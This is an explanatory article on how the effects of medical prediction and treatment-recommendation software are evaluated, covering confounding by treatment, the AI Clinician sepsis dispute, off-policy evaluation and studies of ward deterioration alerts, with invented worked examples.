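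expected deaths = 100 × 0.05 + 900 × 0.11 = 104

With 110 deaths, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.06, and among the asthma patients it is 14 / 5 = 2.8, which looks like a disaster. But the agent replaced clinicians on the same ward, who couldn't have sent anyone to intensive care either:

expected deaths = 100 × 0.20 + 900 × 0.11 = 119

The ratio is really 0.92, and 0.7 among the asthma patients. The agent did best with the patients it seemed to be killing.

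Correcting the model can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a hospital introduces a triage tool that moves 100 asthma patients from intensive care to an ordinary ward, and 20 of them die. The uncorrected model predicts 5 deaths, so the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 4, and the tool has caused about 15 deaths. If someone had already raised the model's risk for asthma patients to 20%, it would predict 20 deaths and the ratio would be 1. This correction makes the model safer for deciding who needs intensive care, but it hides the deaths the triage tool caused.

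### Looking for the marks of treatment

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 admissions with a type of model that people can read, often called a glass-box model. It extends logistic regression by replacing each straight-line term with a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a graph of how one fact about the patient raises or lowers the predicted risk, and the model adds a few terms for pairs of facts. On these data, at least, the model was readable without being less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

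Asthma again lowered the model's predicted risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw the asthma term. But deleting it only treats asthma as irrelevant to risk, and redrawing it replaces an estimate with an expert's guess. Retraining the model without the asthma variable may not work either, because related variables such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

Researchers have since used glass-box models to search four datasets of patient records for signs of treatment, and found two typical patterns. One is a sudden change in risk at a round number. If doctors start a treatment when a test result reaches 100, patients at 99 and 101 are almost equally ill, but only those at 101 get treated, so risk drops there if the treatment works. In the other pattern, risk rises as patients get sicker and then falls at extreme values, because aggressive treatment brings the sickest patients'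 risk below that of healthier patients who didn't receive it.

Such patterns may show where doctors should start treatment earlier. In one dataset, patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, were more likely to die than those with severely raised creatinine. The researchers estimated that this resulted in 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. That estimate holds only if treatment explains the difference. Many people with very high creatinine are on long-term dialysis and fairly stable, while a moderate rise can be a sign of sudden organ failure, so the two groups may differ in more than their treatment.

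The shape of a risk curve rarely shows what caused it. In the pneumonia data, risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump. They suggest that the second might occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, but say it could also be an artefact of the model.

Someone also has to notice that a pattern is odd. The asthma rule stood out because treatment had made asthma look protective. If intensive care had only cut the asthma patients' risk from 30% to 15%, asthma would still have looked like a risk factor, and a doctor reading the graph would probably have approved it. The model would have understated these patients' risk of staying at home by half.

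### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Doctors may withhold a scarce or burdensome treatment from patients who seem likely to die anyway. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that would probably be futile. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model used this way can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

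Their example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival for six months from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, which means the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the results might be:

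| | Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone treated | 40 | 70 | 0.65 |
| After the model: only slow-growing tumours treated | 20 | 70 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model looks better because the gap between the two groups has widened from 30 percentage points to 50.

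The proof covers a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the fact on which the model bases its prediction each have two possible values. Before they have the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment doesn't make the outcome less likely in either group of patients, the AUC cannot fall. Treating only the group with the higher prediction raises that group's outcome rate if no one was treated before, or lowers the other group's rate if everyone was, and either change widens the gap between the groups.

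Whether a higher AUC is good news therefore depends on what doctors did before:

| Whom doctors treat once they have the model | AUC rises, everyone treated before | AUC rises, no one treated before |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | Benefit | Harm |

If the AUC falls instead, every entry is reversed, so a model can also look worse because the treatment it prompted worked. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. However, hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and the researchers leave more complicated policies to later work.

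Another common check is calibration, meaning that of the patients given a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. The radiotherapy model fails this check after deployment, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive instead of the predicted 40%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths for these patients would also show the problem, at 80 / 60 = 1.33. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes no one's treatment or changes it only where treatment makes no difference, so a model that helps patients must lose its calibration too. The usual response to poor calibration is to update the model with recent data. In this example, that would raise expected deaths to 80 and bring the ratio down to 1, so the deaths caused by using the model would be counted as expected.

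The same thing can happen without any model if doctors have long given up early on some group of patients. Suppose 60 of every 100 such patients die, but only 40 would die with full treatment. An AI agent that also gives up early will have a ratio of 1. That ratio is accurate if the comparator is past practice, but it does not reflect the 20 deaths that full treatment would have prevented.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

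Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that models meant to guide treatment predict the risk under each option being considered. For pneumonia, a model would predict every patient's risk of death if treated at home and if treated in hospital. An evaluator could then calculate expected deaths from whichever risk matches the comparator.

Adding the treatment to an ordinary model as another variable does not produce these figures, as the New Zealand blood pressure example showed. Building the model only from patients who had the treatment does not produce them either. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, was built entirely from data on people who had an operation, yet some have suggested using it to decide whether to operate. The patients whom surgeons turned down may have differed from them in ways the model leaves out.

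Estimating a patient's risk under a particular treatment from ordinary records relies on exchangeability, meaning that the patients sent home and those admitted are comparable once recorded differences are accounted for. Doctors send home patients who look well, so the records need to include whatever made them look well, though the final model needn't use all of it as predictors. The treatments also need clear definitions, since "hospital" could mean a ward or intensive care. The predictors should date from before the decision to admit the patient or send them home. MediQual recorded the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may already have reflected treatment.

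Overlap is the other requirement, and the 14,199 records fail it because none of the patients stayed at home. No statistical method could have worked out the risk at home from those records alone. The project later studied 2,287 patients, some of whom were treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, found that a neural network again made the best predictions. During training, the network also learned to predict whether each patient had been admitted, but it still produced a single risk of a bad outcome for each patient rather than separate risks for home and hospital. If doctors admitted every asthma patient, a separate estimate of those patients' risk at home would still be guesswork.

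Randomly choosing which pneumonia patients to send home would solve both problems, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out in 1997 as unethical because it would have sent some severely ill patients home. They suggested instead randomising which clinicians could consult the model, then comparing how the two groups' patients fared. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend essentially the same design, a cluster randomised trial, for any model that guides treatment. The trial directly measures the effect of giving doctors the model, so the measurement doesn't depend on the model's risk estimates being right.

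## Software that recommends sepsis treatment: judging doses nobody gave

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and can lower blood pressure dangerously. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but they differ widely in how much of each they give and when. To judge software that recommends doses, an evaluator has to estimate how many patients would have died on the recommended doses, even though their doctors often gave different doses.

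### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known system of this kind. The software used reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of decisions that earns the highest total reward, to learn from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The team tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States.

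The team cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and defined three things:

- The state is the patient's condition during a step. The team used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort patients into 750 groups.
- The action is the treatment during that step. There were five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, including none, which makes 25 combinations.
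- The reward is +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The team counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action, which gave them a simulated intensive care unit. They then calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the software would not recommend treatments doctors had rarely tried.

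The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time on its advice. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and it rose as actual doses went further above or below the recommendation. Imperial College London announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

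### Why patients who matched the advice survived

Doctors give the largest vasopressor doses to the sickest patients. Suppose that 10% of patients who receive no vasopressor die, compared with 25% of those on a moderate dose and 50% of those on a high dose. A program that recommends no vasopressor for anyone would kill many people in shock if doctors followed it. It would still look excellent in this data, because the death rate is lowest among patients whose treatment matched its advice and rises the further doctors departed from it.

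Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, ran this check on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. They compared a learned policy (a rule that assigns a treatment to each state) with one that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anybody. All three produced a U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where actual and recommended doses agreed. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

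The dose levels explain much of the resemblance. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so on the scale of the graph all but the highest level are close to zero. Unless a policy recommends the highest level, the gap between the actual and recommended dose nearly equals the actual dose, which mostly reflects how sick the patient was.

Deaths also rose when doctors gave less than the AI Clinician recommended. Severity could explain that too, because a dose can fall far below the recommendation only if the recommendation is large, and the software may have recommended its largest doses for the sickest patients. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same argument after it had been criticized, reporting lower mortality where doctors' choices were close to the model's.

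### Reweighting the doctors' patients

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a policy would have performed from data gathered under a different one. The usual method, importance weighting, counts a patient more heavily if the doctors' decisions were ones the new policy would make but the doctors seldom made. For N patients with rewards R:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

wₙ = product over all steps of [chance of the action under the new policy / chance of it under the doctors]

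Both chances depend on the patient's state at that step. If the new policy recommends only one action in each state, a patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation even once gets a weight of zero.

Take 200 invented patients and two decisions about whether to give a vasopressor. The policy under evaluation never gives it.

| | High-risk | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
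| Deaths under the doctors | 30 | 5 |
| Chance that doctors withhold the drug at step 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that they then withhold it at step 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Patients who never receive it | 10 | 60 |
| Deaths among those patients | 5 | 3 |
| Weight | 1 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 10 | 1 / (0.8 × 0.75) = 1.67 |

Counting each death as 1 and each survival as 0 gives:

estimated death rate = (10 × 5 + 1.67 × 3) / 200 = 27.5%

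The doctors' death rate was 35 / 200 = 17.5%, so never treating would be much worse. Without weights, the death rate among the 70 untreated patients is 8 / 70 = 11.4%, which makes never treating look better than what the doctors did.

If the records don't show who was high-risk, the weights can't correct for it. The evaluator sees only that doctors withheld the drug from half of the patients at step 1 and from 70% of that half at step 2. Every untreated patient therefore gets a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.7) = 2.86, and the estimate returns to 11.4%. Importance weighting requires exchangeability at every step, meaning that patients in the same state must be equally ill whichever dose they received.

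A state is a rough summary of a patient, and the recommended treatment can depend heavily on how researchers construct it. Gottesman and colleagues sorted their patients into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original recommendations 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

### How few patients are left to count

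In the invented example, ten high-risk patients account for half of the total weight, and one more death among them would raise the estimate by 5 percentage points. Longer treatment makes the problem much worse. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would get the recommended dose at all 13 steps.

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, a number they call the effective sample size. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

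The AI Clinician's evaluation dealt with this in two ways. The team used weighted importance sampling, which adjusts for the total weight to keep the estimate within a believable range but introduces some bias. They also treated the software as if it would take its recommended action 99% of the time and any of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%, so that every patient had some weight. But if that 1% is spread evenly, one departure from the advice makes the policy's side of the ratio more than 2,000 times smaller, so patients whose doctors disagreed with the software still counted for very little.

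On the test data, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. With rewards of +100 and −100, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of the test patients died in hospital. Halving deaths by changing the doses of two familiar treatments would be very surprising. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed.

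### Adding a model of the outcome

An evaluator can also build a model that predicts each patient's outcome under the new policy. The doubly robust estimator starts with these predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [predicted outcome under the new policy + wₙ × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)]

In this example, "no drug at either step" counts as a single choice. The model predicts that 40% of high-risk patients would die without the drug, when the truth is 50%, and correctly predicts 5% for low-risk patients. Its predictions average 22.5%. Among the ten untreated high-risk patients, the model predicts 4 deaths, but 5 occurred. The extra death has a weight of 10, so it adds 10 / 200, or 5 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 27.5%.

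If the model is right and the weights are wrong, actual and predicted deaths agree on average and the correction is zero. The estimate is therefore right if either the model or the weights are right. But when the records omit severity, both are wrong. The model predicts 11.4% for everyone and the untreated patients die at that rate, so the estimate stays at 11.4%. When there is more than one decision, the estimator applies a similar correction at each step.

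A bad outcome model can also distort the estimate when few patients have any weight, because little data is left to correct it. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the outcome model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. The rewards shrank by 5% with every step in intensive care, so a value of 50 meant that nobody died. A value of 70 required no deaths and stays of less than half their usual length. A doubly robust estimate that used this model favoured the learned policy over the doctors, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers used weights alone.

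### The argument over giving no drugs

Komorowski and colleagues had also scored a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors at all. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the analysis. Gottesman and colleagues had similarly found that one estimator ranked "never treat" above every other policy. Only patients who needed no treatment match such a policy.

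Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, and argued that it therefore can't be compared with the other scores. They added that the same bias would have led the AI Clinician to recommend no drugs in most cases, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This is good evidence that the software did not simply learn to withhold treatment. But it doesn't validate the score of 84.5, because patients who received the recommended vasopressor doses may still have been less ill than others in the same state. Komorowski and colleagues also conceded that the method can give a high score to a policy that would kill people.

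Jeter and colleagues also argued that hard cases could drop out of the software's evaluation when it disagreed with the doctors about them. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the two disagree, the data provide little evidence of which was right, and that nothing indicated a preference for the least sick patients. However, they had chosen the final version from 500 candidates by its score on this measure, which favours candidates whose scores are inflated by error. Testing the chosen version on other hospitals' data helps detect a score that was high by luck, but not one raised by a bias those hospitals share.

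The critics' attempt to rebuild the system was less convincing. Their version used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They gave the example of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their version recommended nothing. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and that the patient was "cherry-picked". They also said the patient's own doctors had tolerated the low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the dose.

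Komorowski and colleagues' simulated intensive care unit also predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, close to the actual 22.5%. This match is evidence that the simulation accurately describes what doctors did, but it can't confirm what would happen if patients received other doses.

The team's rule for excluding patients creates a less noticed problem. The team wanted to leave out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment as futile, so it excluded those whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the data and who died within 24 hours. This rule would also exclude a patient who died because a doctor stopped vasopressors too early, while keeping patients who survived the same decision.

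Both sides accepted that the system was untested. Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Three of its creators had already co-written *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which advises that old records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

### When to start vasopressin

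Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and may then add a second, vasopressin. In a later, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system on 3,608 patients to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They examined its advice on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

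The system would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while doctors gave it to 31%, and would have started it while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when care agreed with the system's rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). As with the AI Clinician, the claim is that patients did better when their treatment matched the advice. But this analysis is much stronger than a U-shaped curve because it reweighted patients hour by hour for recorded severity.

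The result weakened under several reasonable changes to the analysis. When the researchers added hospital and intensive-care-unit characteristics, the odds ratio at the Pittsburgh hospitals was 0.87, with an interval that just included 1. When they gave less weight to later rewards, the overall odds ratio was 0.91, and its interval also included 1. The result also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally.

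The estimated benefit is larger than randomised trials would suggest. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). These trials mostly tested whether to give the drug rather than when, so they don't refute the rule. In one trial of 778 patients, summarised in *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, vasopressin did not improve survival overall, but among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those who did not. That fits the idea of starting early, though subgroup results are often due to chance.

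### How strong hidden severity would have to be

The vasopressin records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value, the minimum strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1:

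E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here √0.81 = 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted to make it greater than 1:

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

A factor that raised the risk of death by 46%, and was 46% more common among patients whose care departed from the rule, could therefore produce the whole result. The same calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1 gives only 27%. The factor would have to act beyond everything the researchers adjusted for, but effects of this size are easy to imagine in septic shock. Murray and colleagues also conclude that relatively small unrecorded differences could matter.

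Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two tests that should find no effect if the analysis is sound. In the first, following the rule was not associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. But hidden severity would hardly affect that either, so this result does little to rule it out. The second test replaced the rule with a blanket policy of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, and found no apparent benefit. This is more reassuring because it resembles the check that the AI Clinician's U-shaped curve would have failed.

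Another kind of sensitivity analysis gives a range instead of a single figure. Return to the invented patients, with their risk group missing from the records, and let the hidden factor change each patient's odds of going untreated by up to some chosen multiple:

| Largest effect of the hidden factor on the odds of going untreated | Estimated death rate if nobody is treated |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
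| 2 times | 5% to 24% |
| 5 times | 2% to 49% |

The doctors' rate of 17.5% falls inside the second range, so the evaluator can no longer claim that withholding the drug saves lives. But that range does not include the true figure of 27.5%. The third range does, but it is too wide to be useful. The data don't show which multiple to choose.

Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, build such ranges into the software. If the range for a patient includes both benefit and harm, the system makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to the doctor. They advise limiting these systems to one decision at a clearly defined moment, with few options, which also avoids the collapse in sample size. They stress that adding patients will not reduce the uncertainty due to hidden factors, though measuring those factors might.

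Sensitivity analysis can defend a large effect. An odds ratio of 0.25 would have had an E-value of 3.4, and a critic would struggle to name an unrecorded factor that strong. But the analysis can't make a modest effect secure, and it adds no information about doses that doctors never gave.

### Tests beyond old records

Neither the AI Clinician study nor the vasopressin study treated anyone on the software's advice. *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, a news report from the time of the original paper, mentions plans for a trial in British hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors use their vasopressin rule at the bedside. Other research has studied how doctors respond to advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scored critical care physicians' choices against experts'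 ratings of the possible treatments. This measures the quality of decisions but doesn't show how many patients would live.

*Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) uses expert judgement for training as well. Doctors reviewed the charts of 2,480 deteriorating patients and recorded which treatments were lifesaving, and the models learned to predict those answers. This avoids mistaking what doctors usually do for what works, but the models learn the reviewers' beliefs. *Position* objects to treating opinion as ground truth and argues that medical AI should be trained and tested on real treatment outcomes. For sepsis doses, where experts disagree and records are misleading, randomisation is the surest way to get those outcomes.

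One such trial is under way for the timing of vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switched every month between a low and a high threshold for starting the drug, in random order. The trial planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day deaths from 33% to 27.6%. Enrolment was due to close in July 2025. If the low threshold saves lives, that would support the software's general tendency to recommend starting early, but the trial does not test whether the software can pick the right hour for each patient.

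## Alerts for deteriorating ward patients: three ways to build a comparison without a trial

Patients on general wards can get much worse within hours, and busy staff may miss the early signs. Many hospitals therefore run software that scores each patient's risk from the electronic record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals use the Deterioration Index, which the company Epic supplies with its hospital records system. Because these alerts already affect care, their evaluators have real outcomes to study, whereas evaluators of the sepsis software had to estimate the results of doses nobody gave. They still need to find comparable patients who had no alert.

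Patients on the same wards who never trigger an alert are a poor comparison, because the software flags the sickest. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) reports that 15.5% of patients who triggered a working alert died within 30 days of admission, compared with 4.2% of those who never reached the threshold. If the alert were blamed for that difference, it would seem to nearly quadruple the risk of death. Researchers have looked for fairer comparisons among earlier patients, patients at hospitals still waiting for the software, and patients whose scores fell just below the threshold.

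### Before and after in New Jersey

Thomas Nahass and colleagues (NEJM AI, July 2026) compared patients before and after 11 New Jersey hospitals introduced Epic's index. The software updates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. When the score reaches about 60, it notifies the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the ward. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals.

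The crude odds fell further:

before: 0.231 / 0.769 = 0.300

after: 0.186 / 0.814 = 0.229

odds ratio: 0.229 / 0.300 = 0.76, a fall of 24%

Adjustment removed about a quarter of the improvement, which means that the later patients were less sick on the measures the researchers recorded. Dividing the later odds of death by the adjusted odds ratio roughly estimates these patients' baseline risk: 0.229 / 0.82 = 0.279, or a death rate of 21.8%. Of the 4.5-point fall in the death rate, about 1.3 points would then come from a healthier group of patients, and the other 3.2 from the alert and everything else that changed.

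The true shift in case mix may be larger. Adjusting for strong risk factors in an ordinary logistic regression tends to move an odds ratio away from 1 even when the groups are equally sick, but here the odds ratio moved towards 1. The patients may also have differed in ways nobody recorded.

One possible reason for the shift is that the alert changed who counted as high-risk. The score depends on what staff enter in the record, including nursing assessments. Suppose that 1,000 patients used to reach the threshold and 231 of them died. After training, nurses record more, and another 330 milder cases reach the threshold, of whom 16 die. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% (247 of 1,330), although no lives were saved. Adjusting for severity would correct this only to the extent that the severity measures captured how mild the extra cases were. The New Jersey hospitals were also changing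 record systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes an alert that went live across the group in March 2024, while the move to Epic's records was due to finish that October.

Exclusion rules can also bias the comparison. Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software sends no alert for patients receiving comfort care. If the study's count of high-risk patients followed the same rule, and the programme led doctors to discuss comfort care earlier, some dying patients would have dropped out of the later group, lowering its death rate. The death rate could also be biased upwards. Staff who act on a moderately raised score may stop some patients from reaching 60, and those who still reach it would then be harder to save.

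Deaths may also have been falling already. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of 292 Australian hospitals in which mortality was falling before the hospitals introduced a rapid response system and kept falling afterwards, with some extra improvement among low-risk patients. The same may be true in New Jersey. In June 2024 AONL, a nursing leaders' organisation, credited the index and a separate sepsis alert with a 20% fall in deaths over two years (*RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*). But the first pilot of the index began in May 2023, so unless "two years" is loose, nearly half of that period came before any of the hospitals used it.

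A falling death rate can hide harm. Suppose the death rate among high-risk patients would have fallen from 23.1% to 17.6% without the alert. The alert would then have caused one extra death per 100 high-risk patients, and the hospitals would still have reported a fall to 18.6%.

The response team's call rates are another reason for doubt. The team was called in 25.3% of high-risk stays before and 37.5% after, or about 12 more per 100 stays. If those 12 patients had a 21.8% baseline risk of death, fewer than 3 would have died without a visit. Saving all of them would still not account for the difference of 3.2 deaths per 100 that remains after adjustment. The extra visits alone are therefore an unlikely explanation, though the team may have reached patients at much higher risk or reached others sooner.

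Comparison wards would help rule out a general trend. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes how Verma and colleagues used them to evaluate CHARTwatch, a Canadian alert. They compared 13,649 general medicine admissions, from before and after the alert was introduced, with 8,470 admissions to specialist wards that never had it. Any improvement that both kinds of ward shared could not be due to the alert.

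### Staggered rollout in California

Escobar and colleagues studied an alert that Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that runs its own hospitals, introduced at 19 sites in Northern California between August 2016 and January 2019. Every hour, the alert's model estimates the chance that a ward patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When that chance reaches 8%, a nurse working remotely reviews the record and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor.

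The comparison group was patients who would have triggered an alert if the system had been running. To find them, the researchers recalculated every patient's hourly scores from archived records, using the same model for the periods before and after launch. They counted time from when a patient first crossed the threshold, whether or not anyone received an alert. This gave them 28,462 hospital stays without the system and 15,487 with it.

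The same rule selected both groups at the same point in their illness, so their severity should be similar, and on the recorded measures it was. Acute severity at admission averaged 98.3 without the system and 97.8 with it, on a scale that goes up to 414. Only the first crossing of the threshold counted, so the treatment that followed an alert could not affect who entered the study. Nurses could still have changed the scores by recording more vital signs, but the researchers found no clinically significant difference in these measurements between the groups.

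The staggered launch deals with time trends. A simple version has two hospitals and two years, with invented death rates:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, alerts from the start of year 2 | 22% | 17% | −5 points |
| Hospital B, no alerts yet | 20% | 18% | −2 points |

A before-and-after study of Hospital A would attribute its whole 5-point improvement to the alert. Hospital B improved by 2 points without the alert, so subtracting that gives an estimated effect of 3 points. Escobar and colleagues made the equivalent comparison across 19 hospitals, using a regression that gave each hospital its own level and fitted one curve to the trend they shared. The method assumes that without alerts all the hospitals would have followed that trend. But only the first three hospitals launched in random order. The order of the rest was based on practical convenience, so a hospital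 that was ready early might have been improving faster anyway.

Deaths within 30 days of a patient first crossing the alert threshold fell from 20.4% to 15.8%, a risk ratio of 0.77 before adjustment and 0.84 after it (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Deaths in hospital also fell by 4.6 percentage points before adjustment, the same as deaths within 30 days, so earlier discharge of dying patients doesn't explain the fall in hospital deaths. The New Jersey figures cover only deaths in hospital, so they can't rule out that explanation.

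Mortality fell at all 19 hospitals, but some of the falls look implausibly large. The last six hospitals had the system for three and a half months or less, yet their crude death rate dropped by about 8 points, compared with about 6 at the first four. A new programme is unlikely to work best in its opening weeks. The earlier patients at those six hospitals date back to 2015, so the crude drop includes several years of general improvement, which the regression is meant to remove. Incomplete follow-up may also have made the drop look larger at the hospitals that launched last, because the researchers counted missing outcomes as survival, and patients who crossed the threshold just before the study ended may not have had a full 30 days of follow-up.

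Escobar and colleagues also looked for harm to other patients, since a nurse responding to one patient's alert is not attending to the rest. Among 504,889 stays that never reached the threshold, the risk ratio for death was 0.97 (interval 0.93 to 1.02), though discharges were very slightly slower. Even at the top of that interval, there would be less than one extra death among these patients for every 1,000 ward admissions. They estimate that the programme prevented about three deaths per 1,000 admissions among the patients who did reach the threshold.

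### Just above and just below the threshold at Stanford

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients on the same wards during the same months. In four medical units at Stanford Hospital, the nurse and doctor received an alert when a patient's score on Epic's index reached 65. The alert prompted them to meet, go through a checklist and consider preventive steps.

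A patient who peaks at 64.8 is about as ill as one who peaks at 65.2, but only the second patient's staff get an alert. Regression discontinuity uses this accident. If everything else about patients changes gradually with the score, a sudden jump in outcomes at 65 must come from the alert:

effect at 65 = risk just above 65 − risk just below 65

Too few patients sit exactly at the line, so the researchers used everyone within 7 points of it and fitted a straight line to the outcomes on each side. Patients near 65 counted for more:

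weight = 1 − |score − 65| / 7

A score of 66 has a weight of 0.86, and a score of 71 has a weight of 0.14. The estimate is the gap between the two lines at a score of 65.

The fitted lines are necessary because risk rises with the score. Suppose the risk of a bad outcome rises by 1.5 percentage points with each point of score, and at a score of 65 it is 30% without an alert and 20% with one. If patients are spread evenly over the 7 points on either side, both groups have an average risk of about 25%, so comparing the averages would not show the alert's 10-percentage-point benefit.

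Gallo and colleagues counted escalations of care, defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. They estimated that the alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 20.1). The study covered 9,938 patients, but only 963 were close enough to the threshold to be included in this estimate. When the band was wider than 9 points on each side of the threshold, the interval included zero.

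Several checks support the design. Patients did not bunch on either side of a score of 65, and their age and other illnesses did not change abruptly at that score. The researchers also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated without sending alerts, either before the launch or on other wards, and found no significant jump in outcomes.

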